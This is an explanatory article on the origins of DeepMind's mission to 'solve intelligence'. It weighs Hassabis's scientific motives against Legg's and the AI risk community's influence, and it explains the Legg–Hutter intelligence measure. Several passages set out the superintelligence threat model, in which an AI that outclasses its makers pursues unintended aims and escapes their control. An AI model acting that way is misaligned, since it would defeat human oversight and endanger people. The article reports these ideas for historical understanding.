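# DeepMind's "solve intelligence" mission and where its story about AGI came from

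## DeepMind, its mission and the dispute over where it came from

Google DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London and part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started it in 2010 as an independent company called DeepMind, with the mission of "solving intelligence". Few people then took the idea of a machine with general, human-like intelligence seriously. The laboratory has since built AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It also develops Gemini, the family of AI models used in Google's products.

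The founders had different backgrounds. Hassabis, a chess prodigy, had designed video games before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg, a New Zealander, had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and met Hassabis at University College London. Suleyman had been a friend since Hassabis's schooldays and later led the company's applied work, including its projects with British hospitals.

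### From 2010 to 2026

Sources disagree about when DeepMind began. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 profile for the magazine *1843*, gives 15 November 2010 as the official date, while others give September. Both dates come from the British company register. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* shows that the company was incorporated on 23 September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited and changed its name on 15 November. Paperwork filed on 8 December made Hassabis a director and Suleyman the company secretary, and removed Tom Pickthorn as a director. This looks like an ordinary shelf company, which a law firm or agent registers under a placeholder name and later hands over to someone who needs a company. If so, November is the better date for DeepMind, because the company registered in September was only an empty legal shell.

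The project is older than either date, since Hassabis showed the DeepMind logo on a slide in San Francisco in August 2010. The company's home page of October 2014, preserved in a copy of DeepMind's *Who We Are*, gave the founding year as 2011, while Oreskovic and Roumeliotis (2014), reporting for Reuters, gave 2012. Companies House filings dated January 2012 are the first to list Legg and Suleyman as directors, although Hassabis counts both as founders from 2010.

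Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Google would not comment on the price, and reported figures vary. AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cites reports of $400 million to $500 million. Hodson gives $600 million, and The Times Magazine gives £400 million, then about $660 million. DeepMind stayed in London and kept its own research programme.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a research group it had started in 2011. Google Brain's researchers had invented the Transformer, the design that underlies almost all large language models. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that the merger would speed progress towards a world in which AI helps solve humanity's biggest challenges. Alba and Love (2023), writing for Bloomberg, called it Google's latest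 move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Both descriptions can be true, and a lot of DeepMind's history can also be read in both ways.

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years, took over running the laboratory and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the changes to employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted the time to influence what came next. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the change as part of a restructuring that followed delayed models and a string of prominent departures. Hassabis (2019) had announced Suleyman's move to Google years earlier, in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*.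 Suleyman now heads Microsoft's AI division, and Legg is still at the laboratory as its chief AGI scientist.

### What the mission sentence means

DeepMind's full mission, according to the Times Magazine, is "To solve intelligence and then to use that to solve everything else." Hodson explains that Hassabis uses "solve" to mean working out how the brain accomplishes its tasks and writing software that can teach itself by the same methods. DeepMind would then use that software on problems people have failed to solve. Hassabis once told the *Observer* that he expected such a machine to master subjects including cancer, climate change, genomics and macroeconomics.

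Hodson writes that the mission statement was the same at the founding as in 2019. The home page of October 2014 carried only the first step, "Solve Intelligence". Both steps were in place when Hassabis spoke at a Google event some time after the sale and, as IBTimes UK reported, likened DeepMind to an Apollo programme for AI. The home page had only a few dozen words, so the omission is weak evidence that the second step came later. The date matters somewhat to the dispute because only the second step gives a purpose. Without it, a company could want to solve intelligence to cure disease, to make money, or to get there before someone more careless.

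DeepMind's goal is to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an AI system able to do practically any cognitive task a person can do. A chess program is not an AGI, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. Hassabis sets a higher bar for AGI than Legg does. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he defines it as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has", including those of the greatest scientists. One test he proposes is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Another is whether it could invent a game as elegant as Go, whereas AlphaGo only found new ways to play Go.

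Superintelligence is a further stage, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly all fields. The usual argument for expecting it starts from the fact that the skull limits the size of a human brain and the body limits its energy supply. A computer program has neither limit, and its owners can give it more processors. Once it is as good as people at everything, including designing AI, it can help build a better version of itself, which can then build a better one again. Futurists call the resulting explosion of machine intelligence the Singularity. Hodson says the whole prospect rests on "a scaffolding of untested presumptions".

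Some people who accept the argument find the prospect alarming. A machine that outclasses its makers might pursue aims they never intended, and they might be unable to stop it. That would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. From about 2000, a small number of writers, researchers and donors, here called the AI risk community, made this case and tried to prevent the outcome. One of the community's first organisations was the Singularity Institute, a non-profit founded around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2006 Yudkowsky, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil launched a conference, the Singularity Summit. Hassabis showed his slide there in August 2010, and DeepMind's founders met Thiel there.

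In its first years, DeepMind built something much more modest, which combined two techniques, neural networks and reinforcement learning. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, each of which takes in numbers, weighs them and passes a result on to others. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections, adjusting them a little at a time until the network gives useful answers. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a reward when the outcome is good, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward.

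The Atari game Breakout was Hassabis's favourite illustration. The player slides a bat along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of blocks, which vanish when hit. DeepMind's program received the screen image and the score, with no instructions on how to play. It played badly at first, but in time it learned to return the ball, and then to send it behind the wall, where it rebounded and destroyed block after block. Google DeepMind says the program, called DQN, learned 49 Atari games from scratch.

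Hodson points out that if someone had moved the bat even slightly higher on the screen, the trained program would have failed until it had practiced for thousands more rounds. The method also depends on a score, which is seldom available outside games. Some researchers at DeepMind and Google told Hodson anonymously in 2019 that they doubted this approach would lead to AGI at all. So in the early years the product was very far from the mission, and the founders needed reasons from elsewhere to believe that one would lead to the other.

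### Four things to trace

A single answer may not explain where those reasons came from and why the company has presented AGI to the world as it has. The founders' aim, the money, the company's governance and its public message may each have a different source, and each can be traced separately.

DeepMind's aim is what its founders wanted to build and why. They could have agreed on what to build while holding quite different views of what would happen when it worked. Hassabis says in the conversation with Manyika that he has always seen AI as "potentially the ultimate tool to advance the frontier of knowledge". Legg believed that superintelligence might cause human extinction.

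Thiel put up £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million and also funded the Singularity Summit. Hodson recounts a talk at the 2009 Summit in which Thiel said that the bigger worry was that the Singularity would take too long to come. DeepMind could therefore have found its money through the AI risk community's conference without the investor sharing the community's fears. After 2014, Google paid DeepMind's bills. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff, charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services and lost £282 million overall.

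Governance means who controls the technology and under what rules. According to one of Hodson's sources, DeepMind and Google signed a contract before the sale that would put any future AGI under the control of a special Ethics Board. Founders who feared AGI would want a clause like that, but so would founders who just didn't want to take orders from Google, and it may not be possible to tell which motive they had from the contract's text.

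Hassabis spoke about building AGI in a talk in San Francisco in 2010, but DeepMind's home page in October 2014 did not use the term or mention danger or scientific discovery. It offered "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms" built from machine learning and systems neuroscience, the study of what the brain computes and how. Dating the ambition from the website would therefore put it far too late, while relying only on the speech would give the impression that the company had always publicized it.

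The quality of the evidence also differs. Hassabis refused to be interviewed by Hodson, who relied on 25 sources, most of them anonymous. For *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby (2026) spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also interviewed critics such as Suleyman, who was by then estranged from Hassabis. Both writers were collecting memories of 2010 after DeepMind had become famous, when everyone involved had reason to remember their own part as important or far-sighted. On the question of origins, filings, talks and web pages from the time therefore deserve more weight than later recollections.

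The answer matters because the AI risk community has been accused of making people want to build AGI by warning about it. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else and had "helped deepmind get funded", as the newsletter Smoking Robot reported. The funding remark refers to an episode described in the blog Millicosm's *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography, in which Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Thiel. The accusation is much weaker if Hassabis would have founded DeepMind, raised the money and promoted AGI without the community's help, because the community's own publicity would then have added less to the attention AGI now receives. But if DeepMind's aim or first money depended on the community, the community's warnings helped create one of the companies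 it worries about. It could also be that the aim was already there and the introduction to Thiel only brought the start forward by a year or two. People who care about AI risk disagree about this themselves. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, one participant asked what evidence there was, beyond the existence of a few companies, that talk of doom drives progress in AI. Another held that market forces would produce AGI sooner or later, with or without the warnings.

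There are three rival accounts of where DeepMind's mission came from. In the first, it came from Hassabis, whose work on games and brain research led him to want AGI as a tool for scientific discovery (the "science framing"). In the second, it came from Legg and the early AI risk community, who believed that superintelligence was possible and might escape human control (the "risk framing"). In the third, the story about AGI was useful to DeepMind because it won the company investors and then independence within Google.

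## The case that the mission came from Hassabis's science

The case for a scientific origin holds only if Hassabis chose AI as his life's work, for his own reason, before he met Legg or came across the AI risk community. He has given the same reason many times. In October 2024, just after learning of his Nobel Prize, he told Adam Smith of the prize's website that he had worked on AI all his life because "I'm passionate about science and finding out knowledge" (*Demis Hassabis*, 2024). On this account, Legg was a valuable colleague and the Singularity Summit was a place to find an investor, but neither gave Hassabis the idea.

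### From chess to neuroscience

Hassabis started playing chess at four, and by 13 he ranked second in the world for his age. Serious players spend a lot of time working out why they made a bad move, and Hassabis says this got him interested in how thinking works. In *Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and AI*, an interview in a book about DeepMind's chess program, he remembers wondering during games how his brain was coming up with its plans.

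Hassabis bought his first computer at eight with prize money from a chess tournament. At about 12, he used methods from David Levy's handbook on chess computers to write his first AI program, which played the board game Othello. The program looked ahead through possible moves, scored the positions it reached and skipped lines of play that could not affect its choice. It beat his younger brother, who was about six.

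At 16 Hassabis joined the games company Bullfrog, where he helped create *Theme Park*. He wrote the AI for the game's thousands of simulated visitors, who reacted to the amusement park each player built, so every game turned out differently. He says he decided at Bullfrog to spend his career on AI, and already had "the kernel of the idea" for DeepMind. "It was a pretty coordinated plan," he told Whipple (2018), in *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*. He planned to learn the theory through a computer science degree at Cambridge, learn to manage people by running his own company, and then do a doctorate in neuroscience to find ideas that computer scientists did not have.

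In May 1997, while Hassabis was at Cambridge, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, Hassabis said that Kasparov's mind had impressed him more than the computer did. Kasparov could also speak several languages and take part in politics, while Deep Blue could not even play noughts and crosses. Its programmers had coded its chess knowledge by hand. Hassabis thought it lacked two parts of intelligence, generality and the ability to learn.

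Go looked like a good way to get at both. It has more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe, so a computer cannot search them all. Every piece is worth the same, so a programmer cannot write a simple rule for telling who is ahead. A program that mastered Go would need new methods, and those might work on other problems. Hassabis discussed this with David Silver, who later led the AlphaGo project. In the book interview, he said these conversations took place at his games company, but in a Stanford talk published by McDowell (2026), he said they took place at Cambridge. According to Hodson, Hassabis told a Japanese acquaintance, Masahiko Fujiwara, in the summer of 1997 that he would one day build a program to beat the greatest human Go player.

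Hassabis founded the games company Elixir Studios in 1998. Its first game, *Republic: The Revolution*, was an intricate political simulation. Hodson connects it with Hassabis's remark to Suleyman at school that the world needed grand simulations to solve its toughest social problems. This is the earliest sign of the wish to "solve everything else", although the method then was simulation and the problems were social. Elixir eventually released a reduced version of the game to lukewarm reviews, and the studio closed in April 2005.

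That year Hassabis began his PhD at University College London. He studied the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for remembering events, and found that patients with damage to it also struggled to imagine new experiences. (An Australian team questioned his findings in 2018.) He says he chose memory and imagination because both seemed essential to intelligence and nobody knew how to build them into an AI system.

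Hassabis met Legg at the university where he did his PhD, so his early programs, his interest in Go, his work at Elixir and his decision to study the brain all came before they met. His decision at Bullfrog would predate the Singularity Institute by several years. If these dates are right, Legg and the AI risk community did not make Hassabis want to work on AI, though they may have changed what he expected AGI to do to the world.

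### Records from before 2009

However, almost all of this comes from Hassabis himself, looking back after DeepMind had succeeded. Records from his years in the games industry support only part of his account.

Hassabis's work in games is evidence of an early interest in programs that learn. In March 2002 the German magazine GameStar noted that he was at first responsible for the creatures' AI in *Black & White*, a game he worked on before founding Elixir. Players train a pet by treating it kindly or badly, and its behaviour changes to match. Hassabis told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he still considers *Black & White* the most impressive example of reinforcement learning in a computer game. He also told GameStar that more believable and advanced AI would bring the biggest improvement in games over the following years. An early company description in SPOnG's *Elixir Studios* lists AI among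 the technologies Elixir was creating.

In these records, though, Hassabis's ambition is to make better games. When GameStar asked what he would build with unlimited time and resources, he described a game that adapts itself to each player. His dream job outside games was playing football for Liverpool. The questionnaire was light-hearted (he also claimed to keep experiments with life forms in his fridge), so the absence of AGI and science from his answers means very little.

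The end of Elixir is harder to fit into a coordinated plan. In Whipple's version, Hassabis closed the studio once he had learnt enough about running a company. But in April 2005, GamesIndustry.biz's *Elixir Studios to close following cancellation of key project* attributed the closure to the cancellation, although the studio still had money in the bank and so presumably had some choice. In a statement printed that month in Shacknews' *Elixir Studios Closes*, Hassabis complained that the industry "no longer has room for small independent developers" with original ideas, which suggests he would have liked to keep making games.

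He had also stepped down as chief executive in June 2003 to spend more time on game development, according to MobyGames' *Demis Hassabis*. That is an odd choice for someone running a studio to learn management, unless five years had taught him enough. The CV in Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis*, however, lists him as founder and chief executive until 2005.

The best evidence for a plan comes from Charles Matthews, who taught Hassabis Go at Cambridge. Matthews told Hodson that Hassabis, at 20, already believed he needed to have certain things in place before going into AI at the level he wanted. Matthews said this more than 20 years later, but he had no company to promote. The story about Go in Japan is weaker than it looks. Matthews explains in *Demis Hassabis profile*, a forum post correcting details in Hodson's article, that the story came from Fujiwara, a mathematician and writer, who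 mentioned it some 20 years after the event. When Matthews asked Hassabis about it, Hassabis did not remember saying it, which at least means he did not make the story up.

Accounts differ on when Hassabis's goal became AGI. The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), an article based on an interview with him, places his move from the narrow AI in his games to the bigger challenge of AGI in 2005. His more recent accounts put the decisive moment in his teens. These could both be true if he chose AI as a career in his teens and settled on AGI in his late twenties. Even the later date falls at the start of his PhD, so it does not help the case for Legg. But none of these early records shows that Hassabis wanted AGI for the sake of science.

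### The brain's software

The Kurzweil Library published its article on 12 August 2010, two days before Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit and a month before the company that became DeepMind was registered. Together, the interview and the talk give a fairly full picture of how he meant to build AGI. He began the talk by rejecting two existing approaches.

Researchers in symbolic AI tried to write down all the rules a machine would need to think. To make a machine recognise a cup, for example, a programmer would have to define a cup, allow for missing handles and odd angles, and then do the same for every other object the machine had to recognise. The approach was popular in the 1980s and 1990s but produced disappointing results. Hassabis thought the brain's mental architecture was too subtle to describe this way. He told Whipple that he had already disagreed with his teachers at Cambridge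 about it, because "we don't know enough about knowledge in our own minds" to turn it into rules.

Other researchers wanted to reproduce the brain's physical networks in a computer. Hassabis told the Kurzweil Library that he ruled out this kind of modelling, which was behind IBM's SyNAPSE project and the Blue Brain project at EPFL, a Swiss university. He said "we are at least 50 years away" from AGI by that method. In the talk he compared the size of the task to mapping every star in the universe. He also thought these researchers were working at the wrong level, like someone who tries to understand Microsoft Excel by examining the transistors that run it.

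Hassabis proposed to look instead for the brain's algorithms, the methods it uses to process information. Software would not have to run these algorithms the way the brain does, because silicon has different constraints from living tissue. As one example, he told the audience that recent studies showed the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them. A program could likewise store and replay its experiences without containing anything that resembles a neuron.

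He was also interested in how people get from perceptions to concepts. In 2010 there was no good machine-learning algorithm for getting from images of streets and buildings to the idea of a city. Hassabis planned to study the problem with brain imaging and recordings from single cells, and then put what he found into an AGI system. He pointed to HMAX as an example of this approach. Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had based HMAX, an object-recognition program, on the visual system.

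The Excel comparison is a good argument against using wiring to understand intelligence, but a weaker one against using it to build intelligence, because an exact copy of a computer would run Excel even if its maker had no idea how Excel worked. The objection to building AGI that way therefore rests on the difficulty of the job and on an estimate of 50 years, and the interview includes no calculation for that estimate.

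Rejecting rules and wiring also leaves options other than the brain's algorithms. A program might learn from huge amounts of data with very little help from neuroscience. Hassabis probably didn't mean to exclude this kind of learning. Hodson gives the title of the talk as "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", but *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), a forum post, lists it as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning".

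The original research plan was very likely Hassabis's own, since it came straight out of his doctoral field. There is much less evidence here about the company's purpose. In the Kurzweil Library interview, he explained how he hoped to reach AGI, but not what he would do with it.

### Why build a general problem-solver?

Hassabis said at Stanford in June 2026 that he had specifically meant science and medicine by "everything else". Physics was his favourite subject at school, and he wanted to know about the nature of time and reality. But there were "too many interesting big questions" for one lifetime, so he decided to build tools that would help the best scientists make faster progress on all of them. He told Manyika that physicists have made little progress on some fundamental questions in more than 50 years, partly because the questions are so complex.

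If the limits of human intelligence hold science back, then a machine that can solve problems in general would be a "meta-solution". People would only have to build it once, and it would help them solve other problems. Hassabis offered a version of this argument at a Google event in 2015, when he explained why DeepMind's mission fitted with Google's aim of organising the world's information. According to IBTimes UK (2015), he described AGI as a process that turns "unstructured information into actionable knowledge".

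The argument gives a good reason to build better tools for science, but those tools may not need general intelligence. Hassabis told Manyika that a problem suits today's AI if it has a huge number of possible answers, enough data (or a good enough simulator) for a program to learn which answers are promising, and a clear measure of success. Go meets all three conditions, because a program can play against itself any number of times and the rules determine who has won. Protein folding meets them too, and DeepMind solved it with a specialised program. In 2018 Hassabis told Whipple that AI might learn to devise hypotheses and design experiments, and then make a breakthrough "at the Nobel prize level". He won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for the protein-folding program, which did not devise hypotheses or design experiments.

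Macroeconomics, one of the subjects he expected AGI to master, is a much worse fit. There have been few big recessions to learn from, economists have no simulator they all trust, and people disagree about what a good outcome would be. An AGI would face the same shortage of recessions and the same disagreements, though it might find clever ways around them. The "meta-solution" works here only if a lack of intelligence is the main thing holding economists back, and that is far from obvious.

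The case for generality is stronger for choosing what to work on. Hassabis told Manyika that "asking the right question is the hardest part of science". In the Nobel interview he said that existing tools could find patterns in data, but a human scientist still had to come up with the right question or hypothesis. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* reports that the AlphaFold program had largely accomplished its task. Once a specialised tool has done its job, somebody has to pick the next problem and build another tool. An AGI could do both, and it could notice connections between fields that few specialists know equally well. Hassabis expects combinations of fields to produce the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years.

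Human scientists can choose questions too, and Hassabis told Smith that the best of them would do "incredible things" with specialised tools. So his plan needs AGI mainly in fields where good questions are scarcer than the means of answering them, which may well be true of fundamental physics. In medicine, where plenty of good questions still need data and clinical trials, a large set of specialised tools looks at least as useful as AGI.

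### General relativity as the test

Hassabis's current test for AGI is whether a system without knowledge of modern physics could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The test reflects the importance he gives to asking questions. He told Manyika that the system's knowledge would stop at 1910, and that the answer for then-current AI systems was "clearly no". Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported a version of the test in February 2026 with a cut-off of 1911.

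With either date, the system would start with much of the material it needed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 had recognised that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces. The system would have to connect these ideas and infer that gravity could be the curvature of space and time.

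In Hassabis's terms this would be invention, the highest of three levels of creativity he described to Fridman in 2022. At the lowest level, a program averages the examples it has seen, such as by drawing a typical cat after looking at millions of cats. He put AlphaGo's new strategies at the next level, extrapolation. For invention, he imagined asking a program to create a beautiful game that takes five minutes to learn and many lifetimes to master, and that two people can finish in an afternoon. Programs in 2022 could not work from such abstract instructions.

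The relativity test follows from Hassabis's definition of AGI, even though hardly any human could pass it. Einstein had the same basic kind of brain as everyone else, so a machine that cannot do what he did has not yet matched the human brain. Hassabis also wants several examples of such creativity, followed by exhaustive checks for weaknesses, because a true AGI should not make elementary mistakes between discoveries. It should also be able to keep learning, which he told CMSWire he regards as "synonymous with intelligence".

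A machine could do most office jobs and still not count as AGI by this definition. Such a high threshold makes sense for someone who wants AGI to make discoveries. Someone who mainly feared losing control of it would want a lower one, since a system might become dangerous long before it could rival Einstein.

However, the yardstick is weak evidence about DeepMind's origins because Hassabis adopted it late. In 2010, the problems he listed were how a mind acquires knowledge and forms concepts. By 2018 he was talking about breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel Prize, and by 2026 about relativity. His public standard for AGI became more scientific as the company's scientific results improved.

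The relativity test would also be awkward to run, because the examiners would know the answer and would have to avoid giving it away in their instructions. If they asked for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity, they would already have done the part Hassabis considers hardest.

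## The case that it came from Legg and the early AI risk community

Before he met Hassabis, Legg had forecast human-level AI, helped to name AGI and written a thesis on superintelligence. Neither man needed the other to give him the idea. But DeepMind's mission can be traced to the AI risk community only if Legg also got his ambition, or his reasons for it, from that community and brought them into the company.

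### Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the name "AGI"

Legg trained in mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American companies that specialised in AI, according to Wood's *Machine super intelligence* (2009), which announced one of his lectures. One of his bosses was Ben Goertzel, a researcher who wanted to build machines with general intelligence. Around this time Legg came across the ideas of Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

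In 2023 Legg told TIME that more than two decades earlier, after reading Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he had settled on a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he started a PhD at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland.

Keach Hagey (2025) gives Yudkowsky a larger part in *The Optimist*, a biography of Sam Altman that Wired excerpted. Hagey writes that a talk Yudkowsky gave at Goertzel's company in 2000 made Legg take superintelligence seriously. So Legg got a date for human-level AI from Kurzweil, but it was Yudkowsky who got him to think about what might come after it.

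Kurzweil is known much more for predicting such machines than for warning against them. If his book led Legg to return to university, Legg might well have become an AGI researcher without hearing Yudkowsky. But both stories appeared in print more than 20 years after the events, and Legg may not be able to separate the two influences. Legg could also have taken superintelligence seriously without fearing it, so the talk in 2000 does not show when he began to worry about extinction.

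Links to the Singularity Institute are a poor guide to what someone believed. In October 2010 Goertzel rejected the institute's warning about AGI in a blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, where he mentioned that he and Kurzweil were both advisers to the institute.

The name "artificial general intelligence" came out of a conversation between Legg and Goertzel in 2002. Goertzel wanted to write a book about the old goal of building a thinking machine, at a time when a typical AI system did only one task, such as playing poker or turning text into speech. Legg recalled on a Google DeepMind podcast, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), that he suggested putting the word "general" in the name. He meant the term to name a field of study, but people online soon started asking when AGI would arrive. They were using it for a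 kind of machine, which needed a definition, and Legg now thinks he perhaps should have supplied one. He and Goertzel later learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the term in 1997, in a paper for a conference on nanotechnology and security.

DeepMind's central term, "AGI", came from people who wanted to build AGI, and Legg did not mention danger when he explained how he chose the term.

### A thesis on superintelligence

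Legg defended his thesis on 17 June 2008, according to *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), a notice from USI, the university in Lugano. His supervisor was Marcus Hutter, who had devised a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. Most of the thesis is about that model, including where it performs optimally and the limits any real computer would face in imitating it.

Legg (2008), *Machine Super Intelligence*, discusses the danger in its closing section, "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?", which takes up about four pages. Legg had drawn most of the earlier chapters from published papers, but this section was new.

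The thesis then won Legg a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Swiss National Science Foundation had paid for the research, and Legg thanked it for backing "blue-sky research" that many funders would not support. The foundation also gave him a grant for his next post. The prize came after he had finished the work, so it is evidence that the institute's supporters admired him, but not that they led him to this research.

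Their attention may still have meant a lot to Legg, because in 2008 there were few other places where someone could discuss the arrival of superintelligence and expect to be taken seriously. Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, used to think his forecast was "pretty crazy", and that both changed their minds in 2023.

### Turning intelligence into a number

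Legg's main technical contribution was a definition of intelligence that could apply to any machine. He and Hutter gathered some 70 informal definitions and reduced them to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this definition into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had published a shorter version in 2006, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*.

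They started with an agent, which can be any system that acts, and an environment, which can be any game, puzzle or task. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins, and earns a dollar when it is right. With fair coins, its best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. DeepMind later used this reinforcement learning set-up for Breakout.

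A general agent should do well in many environments, but there are infinitely many of them, so Legg and Hutter could not give them all equal weight. They gave simpler environments more weight because they regarded a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, and that is the correct answer on an intelligence test, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next one.

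To measure how complicated an environment is, they used the length of the shortest computer program that can describe it, counted in bits. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, since a very short program can print it. A long random string has no such shortcut. Each extra bit of program halves the environment's weight. The intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

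Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K is the length of the shortest program for that environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which cannot exceed 1. Σ adds up the results for every environment a computer could describe.

Suppose only three environments exist, with K values of 2, 4 and 6. A specialist does very well in the simplest one and badly in the other two, while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

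| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 4 | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 6 | 1/64 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **about 0.233** | **0.2625** |

The specialist earns 0.225 from environment A and almost nothing from B and C. The generalist earns only 0.2 from A but another 0.0625 from B and C, so its total is higher.

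A specialist in something complicated does far worse. If it scored 0.9 in environment C and 0.1 in A and B, its total would be about 0.045. Legg and Hutter made this point about Deep Blue. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it carries little weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. It would score lower than a crude program that kept a table of which actions had earned rewards. They added that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless without a lot of human help. Hassabis remembers drawing a similar lesson from the 1997 match.

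However, the measure favours generality only up to a point. In the example, environment A accounts for about three-quarters of the available points, so an agent that scored 1 there and only 0.2 in the other two would get 0.266 and narrowly beat the generalist.

The results also depend on the programming language. An environment that takes two bits to describe in one language might take six in another. If a change of language swapped the K values of A and C, the original specialist's score would fall from 0.233 to 0.045, even though the agent had not changed. Legg and Hutter argued that reasonable languages differ only by a small constant, but each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of four bits changes the weight sixteenfold.

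The score also cannot be calculated exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg took up this problem after co-founding DeepMind. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated random programs in a tiny programming language and used each one as an environment. Short programs turned up more often, which gave simpler environments more weight. They cut off any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They also ran each program twice, the second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. They called an agent's average reward over many programs its "Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient".

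Legg listed DeepMind as his affiliation on this paper, which offers a technical reading of "solve intelligence". He and Veness wrote that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build generally intelligent machines would have no reliable way to measure progress. Under their definition, the goal is to build agents that achieve more across a wider range of environments. This fits quite well with Hassabis's plan to borrow the brain's methods, because it suggests a way to tell whether those methods have worked.

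Human intelligence has no special place on Legg's scale. The agent with the highest possible score is Hutter's model, AIXI, which considers every environment it might be in and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but Legg treated it as a mathematical model of superintelligence. He and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some existing learning programs, given how much of the brain is devoted to human senses. A company that set out to build agents with higher scores would have no natural reason to stop at the human level.

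The formula doesn't measure whether an agent's goals are good. Rewards come from the environment, and a highly intelligent agent would pursue a harmful goal as ably as a useful one. That is close to what the AI risk community feared, but the same formula would suit someone who only wanted to build a better scientist. We can tell from the measure what Legg wanted to build, but not what he thought would happen afterwards.

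### What Legg said in 2009

In August 2009, the year before DeepMind was founded, Legg published a blog post called "Funding safe AGI", which criticised the Singularity Institute's strategy. As he understood it, the institute thought AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a design it could prove correct, had any hope of being safe. Legg compared this to betting on a single, highly constrained horse, which he said meant "almost certain failure".

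He proposed a parent organisation that would act as a kind of venture capital fund for AGI. It would back several promising teams, drop those that stopped making progress and bring in new ones. General ideas about safety would develop in the background. Once a team started to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its particular design as safe as possible.

DeepMind followed only part of this plan, since it was one company looking for investors rather than a fund backing rival teams. But before DeepMind existed, Legg had argued that the way to make AGI safe was to support the people building it. Because he had no company to defend at the time, this is better evidence of a safety motive than anything he or Hassabis has said since DeepMind became famous.

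On 31 October 2009, Legg gave a lecture at Birkbeck College in London to about 50 people from UKH+, a group interested in using technology to enhance humans. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, describes the last of its 43 slides, which set out a possible scenario for the early 2020s. Desktop computers would do a quadrillion calculations a second. Researchers would have powerful learning algorithms for neural networks with many layers, and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards.

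Legg concluded that many groups would then be working on AGI designs modelled on the brain, and that some would get promising results and gain access to supercomputers a thousand times more powerful than the desktop machines. Wood, who chaired the meeting, warned that an algorithm almost at the human level on a small computer might suddenly become superintelligent on a much larger one, with unpredictable results. By then, according to Legg's slide, there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI", meaning no usable method for making such a machine safe.

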